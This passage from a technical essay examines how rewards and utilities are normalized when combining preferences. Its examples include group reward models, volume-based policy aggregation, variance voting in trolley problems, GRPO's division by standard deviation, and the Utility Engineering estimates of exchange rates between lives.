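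The algorithm compares the fitted rewards directly, without aligning the groups' zeros. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's outputs does not change the fitting loss, so the choice data provide no basis for changing that constant from its initial value.

We could fix this by measuring each group's gain over the original language model. If that model produces X and Y equally often, group 1 gains 1 from X and loses 1 from Y, and the reverse is true for group 2. The two responses then tie, whatever constant we add. But we would then be looking for the group that gained least instead of the group that is worst off, and the size of a gain would still depend on how consistently the group chooses.

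In the first experiment, from early 2024, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. The small language model GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained on a single reward, and positive, short reviews with the new method.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the users. As the majority grew to ten times the size of the minority, a single reward model's accuracy at predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. Another language model, trained on that kind of data, beat its original version in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% of those judged by the minority's. The new method raised these figures to 57.5% and 60%.

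These win rates don't depend on anyone's zero, so they are fair evidence that the method helped both groups. But a review can easily be both positive and short. The choice of zero matters most when helping one group means hurting the other. (A later work on combining preferences, *MPO* (2025), objects to the method on practical grounds, namely unstable training and the cost of fitting several reward models.)

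### Replacing rewards with volumes

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) want rules for combining people's preferences that give the same answer under every positive affine transformation of each person's rewards. They consider a program that acts in a changing environment, and several people who each have their own reward function. A policy specifies how likely the program is to take each action in each situation. Choosing the policy that maximizes the sum of the reward functions fails this requirement, because doubling one person's rewards can change which policy is chosen.

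A voting rule could use people's rankings of the policies instead, but there are too many policies to list. Alamdari and colleagues therefore describe each policy by the fraction of time the program spends on each action in each situation. These fractions are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat sides. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies she likes less.

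A change of scale doesn't affect these ranks, because the fractions add up to 1, as the probabilities in a gamble do. (Adding a constant to every step is harmless here because no policy can end the process early.)

Suppose there is one situation with three actions, and each of three people dislikes a different action. The solid is then a triangle. If a policy takes each action a third of the time, the first person prefers it to every policy that takes her disliked action more often. Those policies form a smaller triangle with 2/3 of the original width and height, and so 4/9 of the area. By symmetry, the policy beats 44% of policies for each person. No policy does better for all three, because every policy takes some action at least a third of the time.

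Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is a policy that each person ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the others. (Their example to show that this bound can't be improved uses people who each like one action. With three actions, the even mixture then beats 5/9 of policies, so the example needs people who each dislike one action instead.) Their max-quantile rule looks for the policy whose lowest rank from any person is as high as possible. Another rule, based on the Borda count, maximizes the sum of the ranks.

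The rules were tested on a program that monitors five warehouses but can check only one at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and each person's penalties for incidents were multiplied by a randomly chosen factor. Inequality is measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well.

| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of returns |
|---|---|---|
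| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The sum of rewards gave almost no weight to one person. But the researchers chose the scaling factors at random and scored the results after giving everyone's returns the same range, so rules that depend on the factors were bound to score badly. If larger penalties had reflected greater concern, we might have wanted the program to respond to them. The comparison also leaves out the sum of returns rescaled to the same range, which the random factors wouldn't affect.

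The volumes depend on how we list the actions. If we split the second person's disliked action into two identical versions, the solid gains a dimension. The even mixture of the three original actions then beats 74% of policies for the second person and only 30% for the other two, even though no one's preferences have changed. The max-quantile rule would now choose a different policy. As with duplicate options under variance normalization, we could avoid this by weighting the policies differently instead of using plain volume.

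### Variance voting in a trolley problem

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned variance normalization into a learning algorithm. Their program divides its confidence among moral theories. For each theory i it learns Qᵢ, the total choice-worthiness it can expect after taking an action and then following its current policy. It takes the action with the highest value of

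Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is its confidence in theory i and μᵢ is the mean of Qᵢ over the available actions. To find σᵢ, the program calculates the variance of Qᵢ over the actions in each situation, averages these variances over all the situations it encounters, and takes the square root.

The method therefore falls between narrow and broad normalization. Since σᵢ is the same in every situation, a decision can matter more than usual under a theory. But the situations the program encounters depend on its policy, which depends on σᵢ. Ecoffet and Lehman found that the variances stabilized in their experiments, but they also describe a case where they can't.

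Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with a method in which each theory has an equal budget of votes and spends it strategically. In the experiments, a runaway trolley threatened X people, and the program could intervene, but doing so would harm someone else. With a single decision, strategic voting followed the theory that was assigned more confidence, regardless of X. Under variance voting, the program diverted the trolley more readily as X rose.

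Variance voting also found compromises. In one problem, the theories assigned these values:

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Theory that forbids causing harm | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is 10 and we calculate the variances for this decision alone, equal confidence in the two theories gives totals of about −0.3 for pushing, 0.5 for diverting and −0.2 for doing nothing. Diverting the trolley has the highest total, although neither theory ranks it first. In the experiments, variance voting chose diverting whenever confidence in the two theories was similar, while strategic voting almost never chose it.

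The next problem let the program trigger a disaster with a value of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the other. This was never the best option on either theory, but adding it made the program do nothing in many cases where it had diverted the trolley to save more people. Suppose again that X is 10, diverting kills one person, and we calculate the variances for one decision. The utilitarian theory then prevails if the program's confidence in it is above 50%, but adding the disaster raises that threshold to more than 77%, because most of the theory's variance now comes from the disaster. Adding the disaster didn't affect strategic voting.

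### Dividing rewards by their standard deviation

Many developers now use variance normalization in training without considering fairness between people or theories. In GRPO, a common method, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a scoring program rates each one. The training procedure then subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

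The scores for every prompt then have the same variance, as every decision does under narrow normalization. Two responses that score 0 and 1 become −1 and 1, and so do two that score 0 and 0.01. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that the division is harmful when scores are noisy and close together, because it magnifies the noise. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving it out improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. When scores were sparse and free of noise, leaving it out made little difference.

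Developers often combine several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses this method to design molecules and adds a tiny number to each standard deviation to prevent division by zero.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives two reasons for normalizing each reward separately before adding them. If we add the rewards first, the one with the largest scale dominates. And if one reward tends to be high when another is low, the totals may be nearly equal, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies tiny differences.

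But separate normalization also discards any exchange rate the developer chose on purpose, such as giving up to 10 points for a correct answer and 1 for good format.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Total | Total, normalized | Normalized separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.83 | −0.49 |
| Y | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.41 | −0.68 |

X has the highest total, but training now favours Y and discourages X. If the language model had written only X and Y, they would have tied. How much good format counts relative to correctness therefore depends on which other responses are in the group.

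*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that responses with equal total reward can get different scores when each reward is normalized separately. It presents this as an advantage because the scores keep information about each reward that the total loses. That is reasonable if the units of the rewards are arbitrary results of how someone wrote the scoring programs. But if the developer meant a correct answer to be worth ten times as much as good format, the total already contains the right trade-off.

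A developer who trusts the original units could keep them by leaving out only the division. *GDPO* tested this and found no improvement in training or final results. This result needn't conflict with the earlier finding about noisy scores, because the benefit of leaving out the division depends on the kind of reward.

### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

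Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If we replace every μ by aμ + b and every σ by aσ, b cancels from the top and a cancels from the whole fraction. The fitted utilities therefore have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. (The Bradley-Terry unit isn't arbitrary because that model assumes the same amount of randomness in every comparison.)

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of a good X, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted the curve

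u(N of X) = a·ln N + b,

with a different a and b for each good. They then looked for quantities of two goods with equal utility. In their best-known result, GPT-4o traded about 10 lives in the United States for 1 life in Japan.

This kind of exchange rate is meaningful because two quantities with equal utility on one scale have equal utility on every scale, even if the change of scale preserves only order. The rate also doesn't require comparing different people's utilities, because it describes a single agent's preferences, just as Carol's preferences about being Alice or Bob are hers alone.

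For GPT-4o, the factor of ten between Japan and the United States is a ratio of numbers of lives. It doesn't follow that a life in Japan has ten times the utility of a life in the United States, because on the fitted curve 10 lives don't have ten times the utility of 1 life. Going from 1 life to 10 adds 2.3a, and so does going from 10 to 100. The ratio of the two countries' utilities also depends on b, which we can shift by any amount.

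Even that ratio may hold only for particular quantities. Suppose the curves for two goods are ln N and 2 ln M. Then 100 units of the first are worth 10 of the second, a rate of 10 to 1, while 10,000 units of the first are worth 100 of the second, a rate of 100 to 1. The rate is the same for all quantities only if the coefficient a is the same for both goods. We also can't use the curve to work out what the first life is worth compared with none, because ln N falls without limit as N approaches zero.

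Flaws in the choices used to calculate an exchange rate also affect the rate. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the answers. This keeps a habit of picking the first option from looking like a preference, but it makes a language model that always does so look indifferent. An apparent exchange rate could therefore reflect quantities at which the order of the options determines the answer.

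Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger language models have more similar utilities, measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. This measure doesn't depend on either model's unit, but it does depend on the zeros. Suppose two agents rank three outcomes in opposite orders, one with utilities 0, 6 and 10 and the other with 10, 6 and 0. Their cosine similarity is 0.26, but adding 100 to every utility raises it to 0.997, which makes the agents look almost identical. If we first subtract each agent's mean, cosine similarity becomes the same as correlation. It is then −0.97 whatever units and zeros we choose, which correctly shows that the agents disagree.
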